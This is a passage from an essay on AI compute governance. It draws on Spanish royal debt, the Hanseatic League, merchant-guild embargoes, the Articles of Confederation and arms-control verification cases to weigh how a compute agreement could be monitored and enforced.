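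Bankers outside the network also had reason not to lend to the king. The Fugger family of Augsburg considered it in 1576, when he badly needed money for his army in Flanders, but Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the Spaniards would drain them and then default on them as well. The king needed more than the Fuggers could lend, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese, and he would then have little reason to repay the Fuggers. Economists call this "cheat-the-cheater" enforcement, in which any lender who breaks the boycott expects the borrower to cheat them next.

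No banker lent to the king until he settled in 1577. He agreed to repay an average of 62% of what he owed, and the bankers gave him a large new loan. After his last default, in 1596, the bankers lost only about 20% of what he owed them.

The Genoese tried a second punishment by refusing to move the king's money to Flanders, where he had to pay his troops, but this failed. German and Spanish bankers moved the money instead, which was much less risky than lending him more. About 1.25 million ducats a year reached Flanders during the default, including coin that the Crown shipped itself. This was slightly more than the average for the previous four years.

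This league of lenders had no court, staff or right of inspection. It kept a powerful king borrowing from its members and settling with them for decades, but it didn't make him keep his original promises. He defaulted when royal revenue was low, and the bankers could treat the defaults as bad luck and bargain over the loss. Members of a compute agreement would find it harder to forgive a violation, because training a forbidden model can't be partly undone the way a debt can be partly repaid.

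### What one country's history can prove

A single case can refute a general rule. Philip's loans refute the claim that no one will lend to a ruler who defaults, and the events of 1710 refute the claim that a parliament with a veto is enough to keep credit cheap. A case can also show that a mechanism operated at least once, especially when a document like the Fugger letter records someone's reasoning. Even so, Drelichman and Voth admit that they don't know exactly what the Genoese families were thinking.

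It is much harder to tell how much difference an institution made. England changed its constitution, went to war, founded a bank and developed party politics within a few years, and there is no otherwise identical country that kept the old constitution to compare it with. North and Weingast grant that the common law could plausibly have forced responsible government on the Stuarts eventually anyway. England also attracts study partly because it later became rich and powerful, while countries that constrained their rulers and gained nothing from it get less attention.

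Comparing more countries would help, but governments don't adopt constraints at random. *Political Institutions and Sovereign Borrowing*, Saiegh's study of nineteenth-century Argentina, models governments that differ in how risky they are to lend to and that adopt their institutions for their own reasons. Constraints lower borrowing costs in this model. But if the riskiest governments are the ones that have to accept constraints, a simple comparison of interest rates could make the constraints look useless.

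### From kings to AI companies

Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, applies North and Weingast's argument to AI companies. Hall's main example is the "constitution" that Anthropic has published for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic tells Claude, among other things, to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including any by Anthropic itself. Hall admires the document but says it isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. Hall compares this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened policies did not bind his successors.

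As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board or an employee petition could delay the release of a model by 90 days while independent reviewers examined it. A company that feared falling behind its rivals could promise to accept outside review once they did the same. Hall also suggests that a company that credibly bound itself might attract better researchers and more trust, much as England attracted capital.

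The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy lacks most of what made the English settlement hold. Parliament controlled money that the king needed, and its supporters had shown that they could remove him. Hall's board could neither cut off a company's funds nor replace its management, and after 90 days the company could go ahead. The board's powers would also begin when a model was nearly ready for release, but a promise about compute has to bind before the training run. English kings accepted limits because they had lost a long and often violent struggle, whereas Hall is asking companies to accept them voluntarily.

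A board with only the power to delay could still be useful. A ninety-day delay would give a government time to act, and an outside body that knew what was happening inside the company could warn the government. The government would then do the enforcing, and Hall's board would be closer to a monitor than to a parliament.

### What could anyone withhold?

Lenders had advantages that the members of a compute agreement may lack. The king spent each loan and soon needed another, so every year they could refuse him a new one. They also needed no inspectors, because they knew on the due date whether he had paid. Cheating on compute may stay secret for months, and what the other members can withhold in response depends on which member cheated.

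A monitoring agency would need money, staff and access from its members. Members could withhold all three if its inspectors leaked secrets or favoured one side, but a member that planned to cheat could do the same, and would have the strongest reason to. Parliament's practice of setting taxes aside for lenders suggests a partial answer. Members could pay several years of the agency's budget in advance and agree that only a joint vote could freeze it. They can't provide access in advance, because a government can close its data centres to inspectors whatever it has signed.

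A leading state needs a steady supply of new chips to keep its lead. If its stock of compute would otherwise double every year, one year without deliveries would leave it with half the compute it would have had, and two years would leave it with a quarter. This loss would be serious but too slow to stop a forbidden run already under way.

A chip boycott would also lack the protection that kept the Fuggers from lending to Philip. They expected him to default on them, but a chip seller who takes payment on delivery doesn't face that risk. The members of a supplier club would have to enforce the boycott on each other, as the Genoese families did. The supply chain gives them some means to do so, because a Taiwanese factory that broke the boycott would still depend on Dutch machines and, for most AI products, on memory from South Korea or the United States. The club would have the least power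 over the United States, which is home to one of the three memory makers and could put heavy pressure on the other members.

A frontier developer that relies on outside capital is in some ways more like a Stuart king. It spends what it raises and has to ask for more, so investors could refuse to fund a company that broke its promise. But investors might also profit from the model that the promise forbade. In that case, like English landowners without the Whig alliance, they could protect the promise but would gain if it were broken. Employees who oppose a training run have more reason to stop it, and they can refuse to work on it. Their refusal would matter much less if AI could do their jobs.

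## Leagues and central states in European and American history

The Genoese bankers had no common government, but they made Philip II settle by refusing to lend to him. Members of a compute agreement would have to do more. They would have to pay for inspectors, make each other comply, and convince outsiders that a promise made in the group's name binds every member. Leagues of trading towns in medieval Europe tried to do all of this while nearby kings were building centralised states, so historians can compare the leagues with those states.

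### Spruyt's case for the sovereign state

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt made this comparison in the book *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* and the article *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (1994). Spruyt asks why sovereign states had displaced their main European rivals by about 1650, although those rivals had looked at least as strong in 1300.

Long-distance commerce revived from the eleventh century and towns grew with it, but law and money still suited farming villages. England had perhaps 25,000 local variations in weights and measures. About 300 lords minted coins in France and 600 in Germany, and northern France had some 300 local legal codes. A merchant far from home could not easily tell what a coin was worth or which court would enforce a contract.

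Three kinds of government offered townspeople something better. In a sovereign state, such as England or France, one ruler had final authority inside fixed borders. An Italian city-state also had borders, but the dominant city left its subject towns a lot of autonomy. A city league, the usual form in Germany, had neither borders nor a common ruler. In 1450 it was not obvious that sovereign states would win, since Venice had 60% more revenue than France.

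Spruyt's next premise is that a central ruler was better at stopping members from profiting at the group's expense. A lord with a mint could gain by putting less silver in the coins, and a town with its own measures could cheat its customers. French kings reduced the number of mints from about 300 to about 30 by the early fourteenth century. They had less success with weights and measures, and were still issuing edicts about them in 1579. The German leagues tried to agree on common coins and measures and mostly failed, because no town could make another comply.

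A sovereign could also make more believable promises to outsiders. If a king signed a treaty, his partners knew which people and territory it covered and expected him to enforce it there. Sovereign government spread through imitation and exclusion. German princes copied the administration of sovereign states, and towns left their leagues for the protection of princes. When European powers negotiated the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, the princes refused to recognise the largest league, though they let three of its cities take part separately.

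Spruyt's evidence on promises is almost entirely about whether a government can make its own people comply. A government that signs a limit on training runs must also be trusted to comply itself. English kings before 1688, for example, could bind their subjects but would not reliably keep their own promises to lenders.

The Dutch Republic is hard for the theory to explain because it was a leading power of the seventeenth century but had no formal sovereign. Spruyt replies that Amsterdam produced much of the revenue and effectively ran the country. If so, a league with one dominant member can do much of what a central state does.

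### A league that would not list its members

The Hanseatic League, or Hansa, was an association of 160–200 mostly German towns that controlled most of northern Europe's trade. Its parliament, the Diet, made decisions for the whole league and left each town to carry them out. The Diet also negotiated treaties for the league, but each town could choose whether to ratify them. In 1437 the Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, but the league insisted that England still owed those towns the treaty's concessions.

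In the sixteenth century, English negotiators asked the Hanseatic League for a list of member towns so that they could tell which ships had a right to the league's privileges. The league refused because it feared that the Crown would offer separate deals to individual towns. According to Spruyt, this fear was realistic. But the league also used its loose organization as an excuse. When England complained that Hanseatic ships were committing piracy, the league answered that it had no control over individual towns.

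A compute agreement could have the same problem with which companies and data centres it covers. If a government claims the benefits of membership for all its firms but says it cannot take responsibility for a particular cluster, its partners are in the same position as the English negotiators. Members may also have an honest reason to keep the list short, because a full register of data centres would be useful to an enemy.

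Outsiders could exploit the Hanseatic towns' distrust of each other. A Danish king once granted privileges to the whole league, then announced that they belonged to the Wendish towns and not to the Prussian ones. The Prussians wrongly concluded that the Wendish towns had made a private deal. A shared office that told every member what the others had agreed could have prevented this mistake, even if it had no power to punish.

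Leagues could also be slow to act. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (Abramson, 2017) describes the defeat of the Swabian League, another association of German towns, at Döffingen in 1388. The League's army outnumbered the enemy, but some forty commissioners from the member cities had to consent to each manoeuvre. If inspectors needed that kind of consent to enter a data centre, a 30-day training run might end before they got in.

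### Why one merchant's boycott fails

Leagues were much better at withholding trade. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that this ability helped rulers make credible promises to foreign merchants. A ruler who wanted trade would promise visiting merchants protection. Once they had arrived with their goods, he could rob them, or save the cost of protecting them and let his subjects rob them. Merchants who foresaw this stayed away, which left both sides worse off. Merchant guilds, which were associations of traders from the same town or region, made the promise believable because they could organise their members to withhold trade in response.

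*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's later version of the model, shows that a cheated merchant's refusal to return is not enough to deter a city from cheating. When trade has grown as large as it profitably can, one merchant makes almost no difference to the total, so the city loses almost nothing when a victim stays away.

Suppose x merchants bring a city trade worth 200x − x² a year. Trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The city collects 10% of it in tax and spends 8% of it on protection, for a profit of 200 a year. Leaving ten merchants unprotected saves the city 80. If those ten never return, the other 90 take over most of their business and still bring in 9,900, so the city's profit falls by only 2 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those future losses are worth 18 today, less than the 80 saved, so the city gains by cheating. Word of mouth among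 the victims' friends does not solve the problem, because the city can cheat one or two merchants at a time and lose only a few others.

A guild can withdraw all the merchants from the city. Greif assumes that the guild's chance of discovering the abuse is at least as large as the share of merchants cheated, which here is one in ten. A complete embargo would cost the city 1,800, so the city's expected loss is at least 180, more than the 80 it saves by cheating.

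But an embargo also makes each remaining merchant more valuable to the city. When few remain, the city has a strong reason to treat each of them well and can credibly offer them protection without a guild. In this example, it could credibly protect up to 71 merchants, who would bring in 92% of the old trade.

| Who stays away | Trade left | Future profit lost | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
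| The ten victims | 9,900 | 18 | Certain | 18 |
| Everyone | 0 | 1,800 | 1 in 10 | 180 |
| All but 71 merchants | 9,159 | 151 | 1 in 10 | 15 |

Only a complete embargo costs the city more than the 80 it saves, so the guild has to punish members who keep trading. Many guilds could do this because they controlled valuable privileges at home, such as the sole right to sell retail in their town. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who defied the guild could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the other members.

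Even a complete embargo works only on a city that cares enough about the future. In the model, the cost of protection must be no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the city's profit, where δ is the discount factor. If protection costs 8 and the profit is 2, the condition holds at δ = 0.9, where the limit is 18, but fails at δ = 0.5, where the limit is 2. This is the same condition that determines whether states cheat, applied to cities.

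Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) dispute the view that guilds had to discipline their members. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, they argue that guilds needed the power to restrict membership but no internal means of enforcing embargoes. On either account, a guild open to everyone would have been less useful.

The model also explains why powerful rulers let foreign merchants organise against them. A ruler whom nobody could punish had trouble attracting trade. A country that leads in AI could have a similar reason to let other countries coordinate, if it wants them to believe it will share the benefits later. Coordinating would help those countries hurt the leader, but this is harder when the leader already has most of what it wants from them.

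### The embargo of Bruges, 1358–60

Bruges, in Flanders, was one of the great markets of northern Europe. From 1252, German merchants there had a Kontor, an office that represented them to the city. Any German trader in Bruges could join, but the Kontor had no power over traders in their home towns.

This weakness showed in 1280, when the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg to protest against mistreatment. Bruges negotiated a new agreement after two years, but then kept its promises to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards and ignored those to the Germans. The German towns became stricter with each other. When Bremen refused to join an embargo of Norway in 1284, the others shut its merchants out of every German Kontor. The Germans embargoed Bruges again from 1307 to 1309, this time alone, and secured better treatment for about forty years.

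The next dispute began around 1350. German merchants had suffered losses in Flanders during the war between England and France, and Bruges refused to compensate them. In 1356 the Hansa held its first general Diet, which put the Kontor under its authority, and in 1358 it declared an embargo. Any town or merchant who disobeyed would be excluded from the league forever.

Bruges tried to split the towns by offering trade privileges to some of them. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. In 1360 Bruges came to terms, and the two sides wrote down the merchants' privileges in enough detail to prevent one-sided interpretations later.

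This sequence fits the theory well, since Bruges gave way to the Germans only when they could discipline each other. But Cologne may have had reasons of its own to refuse. An embargo also worked despite Kampen's defection, which shows that a boycott can succeed without full participation if the outsiders are small enough.

The league that held together against Bruges could not get its members to ratify a treaty with England. Spruyt and Greif both draw on the standard history by Philippe Dollinger, so they differ less over the facts than over what they want a league to do. An embargo requires each town to stop trading with one place, and other merchants there can see who has stayed. A treaty may require a town to accept foreign competitors or help pay for a distant war, which is harder to check and easier to postpone. Members of a supplier club might therefore be good at refusing to sell chips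 but bad at keeping limits on their own training runs.

Greif reports that once the Hansa's merchants were safe, the league used its strength to crush rival traders. A supplier club could likewise begin by punishing cheats and end by protecting its members' chipmakers. Countries outside the club would then have a good reason to build their own supply chain, which would weaken the club's hold over them.

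### America under the Articles of Confederation

The thirteen American states formed a league while fighting Britain for independence. Under its charter, the Articles of Confederation, Congress could not tax anyone. It divided the cost of the war among the states by sending each a request, called a requisition, for money or troops. Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation* explains that each state's share of the money depended on the value of its land, and that its legislature had to pass the taxes. Congress had no way to penalise a state that did not pay.

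An army that defends the whole union protects a state whether or not that state has paid for it. Dougherty (2001), in *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*, finds that the usual theory of public goods predicts contributions from one state at most. Each state could also excuse itself by pointing to the others, and Edmund Randolph, a Virginian politician, complained that "the probable delinquency of other States has been the pretext for non-compliance". States often fell short, but they kept contributing more than the theory predicts.

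One explanation for the states' contributions is that state politicians were patriotic. Dougherty tested another, that states gave more when they gained locally, by comparing contributions with the army's movements and with the federal debt held by each state's residents. States did give more when giving brought troops nearby or payments to their own citizens. Dougherty's *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) similarly found that states mostly acted as the Federalists, who wanted a stronger central government, said they did, helping the army when it was protecting their own interests.

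Members of a compute agreement might pay for monitoring on the same basis. A government would willingly fund inspections of its main rival, and perhaps of any site near its borders. It would have less reason to pay for inspections in a country it doesn't fear, even if a dangerous training run there would threaten everyone.

Local gains were not enough to keep Congress solvent. In 1785 it asked the states for $3 million, of which 30% was for running the government, 30% for foreign lenders and 40% for Americans who held its bonds (Macmillan, *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*). The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. The next year, indebted farmers in Massachusetts rose in Shays' Rebellion. The states could have paid for a national army (Cain and Dougherty 1999, *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*), but each had an incentive to hold back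 its share.

Congress tried to raise its own revenue with a 5% tax on imports, which required an amendment that all thirteen states had to approve. Macmillan's *The War Debt and the Newburgh Conspiracy* reports that the proposal failed in 1781 and again in 1786, each time by a single vote. A monitoring agency could face the same problem if its founders left its funding for later and let any member veto it. To avoid this, they would have to put a funding source in the original agreement. A small levy on each advanced chip would be easy to collect because there are so few manufacturers.

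The league also had trouble keeping promises to foreigners, as the Hansa had. In the peace treaty of 1783, the United States promised not to obstruct British creditors trying to recover debts. States passed debt-relief laws that broke this promise, according to an Independent Institute review of George Van Cleve's history of the period. Congress could not make them repeal the laws, and meanwhile it was struggling to get British troops to leave their forts in the west.

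The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax people directly, raise its own army and regulate trade between the states. A Jotwell review notes that the framers justified many such powers as remedies for the states' failure to act together. The Constitution also made treaties binding on state judges. The framers avoided the unanimity rule by writing a new agreement that would take effect once nine states ratified it, and only among the states that did. Supporters of a compute agreement could do the same if a single country were blocking reform, though not if that country were the United States or China.

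The Articles of Confederation had some successes. Teaching American History points out that under them the states won the Revolutionary War and settled overlapping claims to western land. It is hard to know how much central power contributed to the Constitution's success, because the states it joined had just fought on the same side and had no rival armies of comparable strength. A central authority over compute would have to govern countries that plan for war with each other.

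### The long survival of small states

If central authority was a large advantage, weaker forms of government should have disappeared fairly quickly. Abramson used maps of every European state from 1100 to 1790 to check how long small states lasted, counting a territory as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation.

The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Among states that had already lasted a century, a large one (at the 75th percentile of size) was about a third less likely to survive the next period than a small one (at the 25th).

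Abramson attributes the small states' survival mainly to wealth. Rich towns could hire soldiers, so they did not need a large population to defend themselves. Abramson uses variation in climate to separate cause from effect, and finds that the growth of towns led to smaller and more numerous states.

These results weaken Spruyt's argument less than they seem to. Abramson mainly argues against the theory that war favoured large states, which Spruyt also doubted. The data treat the Hansa's independent cities as separate states and do not include the league as a competitor, so they can show that small governments lasted, but not whether they did better inside a league or outside one. Leagues may even have helped small cities last by giving them protection they could not provide alone.

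The conclusion about war also depends on how researchers count the states that disappeared. In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues combined Abramson's border data with records of 346 wars between 1490 and 1790. Small states were more likely to disappear in wartime, and large ones in peacetime, often through royal marriages and inheritance. The probability that two random points in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 0.09 to 0.23. Most states were still small in 1790, but a few large ones held a growing share of the land.

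### From medieval towns to compute

Central states may have succeeded because they could make their members comply or because they could conquer their neighbours, and war makes it hard to tell which. Spruyt argues that good internal organisation itself helped cause military success, which is plausible but makes the two explanations very hard to separate. Acharya and Lee (2018) offer another possible explanation in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*: rulers respected each other's borders as a kind of cartel, which let them keep taxes high because they weren't competing for the same subjects. If so, the system may have lasted because it suited rulers, whether or not it made their promises more reliable.

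The evidence also comes from very few cases. Spruyt treats the Hansa as typical of city leagues, so much of the comparison rests on one league and two kingdoms. The Hansa had other troubles, including new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and the migration of the herring. The American states are a single case, and the people who won the argument in 1787 had a strong reason to describe the old system as hopeless.

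The surviving records probably make leagues look weaker than they were. If a threat of embargo was strong enough, the threatened city gave in and the league didn't have to carry it out, so chronicles contain more about the threats that failed. On the other hand, historians study the Hansa because it lasted for centuries, and they give much less attention to leagues that fell apart after their first quarrel.

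The Hansa succeeded partly because it could withhold something Bruges needed, and a club of suppliers could similarly withhold advanced chips. Fewer parties matter in chip supply, which makes defections easier to detect but each member harder to replace. The Hansa could have expelled Cologne and continued, while a chip embargo without the Netherlands or Taiwan would soon fail. The export-control clubs of the Cold War are a closer match in this respect.

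German merchants took 76 years, from the first embargo of Bruges to the Diet of 1356, to find out what was wrong with the Hanseatic League. The Americans replaced the Articles of Confederation only about six years after ratifying them, but even that could be too slow for a compute league if a secret training run can produce a lasting lead in months. Its members would therefore have to settle in advance what the Hansa worked out by trial and error, including who belongs, who can order an embargo, and what happens to a member that keeps selling during one.

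## Arms control: detection, punishment and the form of the institution

Arms negotiators long neglected the question of how to respond to violations, which a league settles when it agrees in advance how to treat members who break an embargo. In January 1961, while diplomats were arguing over how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after a detection. A country that catches a cheat, as A caught B training its forbidden model, must still respond. Iklé (1960) had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

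*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) reviews the consequences Iklé considered for a state caught cheating. World opinion would do little because people forget quickly. Economic sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might not want to put its other policies at risk over a breach that had already happened. That left military responses, which could be restorative or punitive. Restorative measures bring back the balance of forces that would have existed without a treaty, but a state that expects nothing worse might as well try cheating, since it gains if it escapes notice and is back where it started if it doesn't. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had never signed, but the victim has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. In the cheating condition, restorative measures amount to a return to open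 racing, and punitive measures are the extra penalty S.

Roberts adds two difficulties that grew as treaties took in more countries. The first is that a breach may threaten only some members. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. The second is that members may doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, failed to convince its own friends, and had more trouble persuading them afterwards. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that American governments are slow to confront violators because they want to protect the negotiating process.

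### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals seldom agree to arms control. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including terms that winners imposed on losers. That is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because of a transparency-security trade-off. In their account, a state can always remove the fear that it is secretly cheating by letting inspectors in, but states refuse because inspectors would see other things too.

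In their model, B can try to arm and A can watch. Each attempt costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A notices the attempt with probability p. A rewards B for holding back, and R is the most it can afford to offer. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. B keeps the deal if

δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]R ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose, either because A catches it or because the new weapons become known. The right side is what B can expect to gain from trying. A has to watch more closely when an attempt is likely to succeed sooner. With δ = 0.9, R = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, A needs only a 10% chance of noticing an attempt that has a 10% chance of success in each period. It needs a 31% chance if the chance of success is 20%, and 56% if it is 30%.

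A may be able to monitor B closely enough from outside, with satellites and spies. Otherwise B has to open itself to inspection, and A then learns things that would help it in a war. Beyond some level of openness, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. No agreement is possible if A needs more openness than B can safely allow.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat, because A would learn of a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. Such prompt detection is doubtful for compute. The model assumes periods short enough that a cheat makes only modest progress in each, and a training run may progress faster than that.

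One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that both hid his weapons programmes and protected his life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had people on the inspection teams. In recordings the Americans later captured, Iraqi officials discuss whether letting inspectors in would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

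Inspections can also endanger a state by showing how weak it is. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without any inspections, since spies could easily see a ship that took years to build in an open yard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. Its naval minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", because France might then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A government that has fewer working chips than its rivals believe might refuse inspectors for the same reason.

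The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending a milder trade-off would have prevented, since other obstacles might have been enough to stop a deal in each case. The Iraqi evidence is the most persuasive because the recordings show officials weighing the trade-off as they made decisions.

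Vaynman's book adds a reason why deals sometimes appear at unlikely moments. Rivals who are sure the other side will cheat don't negotiate. Political upheaval can make them less sure, and a deal with intrusive inspections then becomes worth trying. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers had been studying President Reagan's falling popularity. The two governments signed a missile treaty that December.

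### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 technologies that have both military and civilian uses, counted as 29 cases because some changed over time. It considers how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. It also considers how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors will see.

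| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology: some agreements, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

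It is hard to tell from outside whether a nuclear plant is civilian or military, because the same plant can make fuel for power stations or bombs. But nuclear plants have few uses and are usually separate from other military work, so an inspector inside one learns little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would make an attack less likely by reassuring Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

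The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections of space systems could create an unacceptable security risk.

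The two studies explain one important success differently, although Vaynman worked on both. Talks on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets themselves, since by then the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched its spacecraft from large, well-known sites. Both changes probably helped. If the changes in the rockets mattered, countries could make compute easier to monitor not only with better sensors but also by agreeing to build their largest training sites so that they look and work differently from sites that serve customers.

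Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because only access to an AI system's inner workings would show what it was for, and states will use AI too widely to allow that access. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of which ones they have, though other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast concerns AI systems and doesn't settle whether states could agree to limit chips. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data.

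### Four broken promises

**The INF Treaty.** In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The final treaty let each side watch the gates of one missile plant in the other's country. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and after that each side relied on its own intelligence.

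American officials say that Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one, so that each test could pass as legal. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, roughly six years after the first tests. Russia denied the accusation and deployed the missile. In 2019, after five more years of complaints, the United States left the treaty and within weeks tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Russia kept its missile after this response, which was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense.

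**Iraq before 1991.** Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked by visiting the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, usually about twice a year. In the early 1980s Iraq began secret work on enriching uranium for a bomb. It used undeclared sites and buildings in the same complex that inspectors were visiting.

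The inspectors missed the programme for about ten years, and American intelligence didn't know how far it had gone. It came to light after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. Much of Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. The Council kept severe sanctions on Iraq and had inspectors destroy the equipment. This was the harshest response in the four cases, but the Council had first imposed the sanctions because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

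**North Korea, 1992–2003.** North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, IAEA laboratories tested samples from the site and found that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to see two places where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

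The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea would freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator believed that sanctions had helped persuade North Korea to agree. In the late 1990s North Korea secretly began work on enriching uranium instead. The United States confronted it about this in 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

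**Soviet biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By 1974 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

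In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got firm evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, about fifteen years after it began, when the head of one of its institutes defected to Britain. They raised the matter in private, partly because they didn't want to weaken the reformist Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on visits to each other's sites. The visits ended a few years later, before outsiders had seen Russia's main military laboratories.

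Fearon's model of detection delays gives a rough way to judge these intervals. With the payoffs used earlier, the longest delay that still deterred cheating was nearly seven years for a patient party and about eight months for a very impatient one. The Russian missile was detected just within the limit for a patient party, while the Iraqi and Soviet programmes went undetected for much longer. Only North Korea's false declaration was detected within the limit for a very impatient party.

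Faster detection didn't bring a stronger response. North Korea, which inspectors caught soonest, received an offer of reactors. Iraq suffered most because it had just lost a war it had started for other reasons. None of the four governments faced a punishment the other parties had agreed on beforehand, so these cases provide little evidence about whether such a punishment would have deterred them.

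### American and Russian limits after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons each, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* explains. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that France and Britain join future talks.

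Russia said that it would still respect the limits, and the United States had to judge this without inspectors. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the State Department concluded in January 2025 that Russia might have gone over the warhead limit by a small number during 2024, but had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. Outside monitoring was therefore good enough to rule out a major breach but not a minor one. That might be acceptable with 1,550 warheads on each side, but less so for compute if a single forbidden run could bring a decisive lead.

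New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year and that the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. An arrangement like this has to be self-enforcing, because each side's only protection is its ability to add warheads if the other does.

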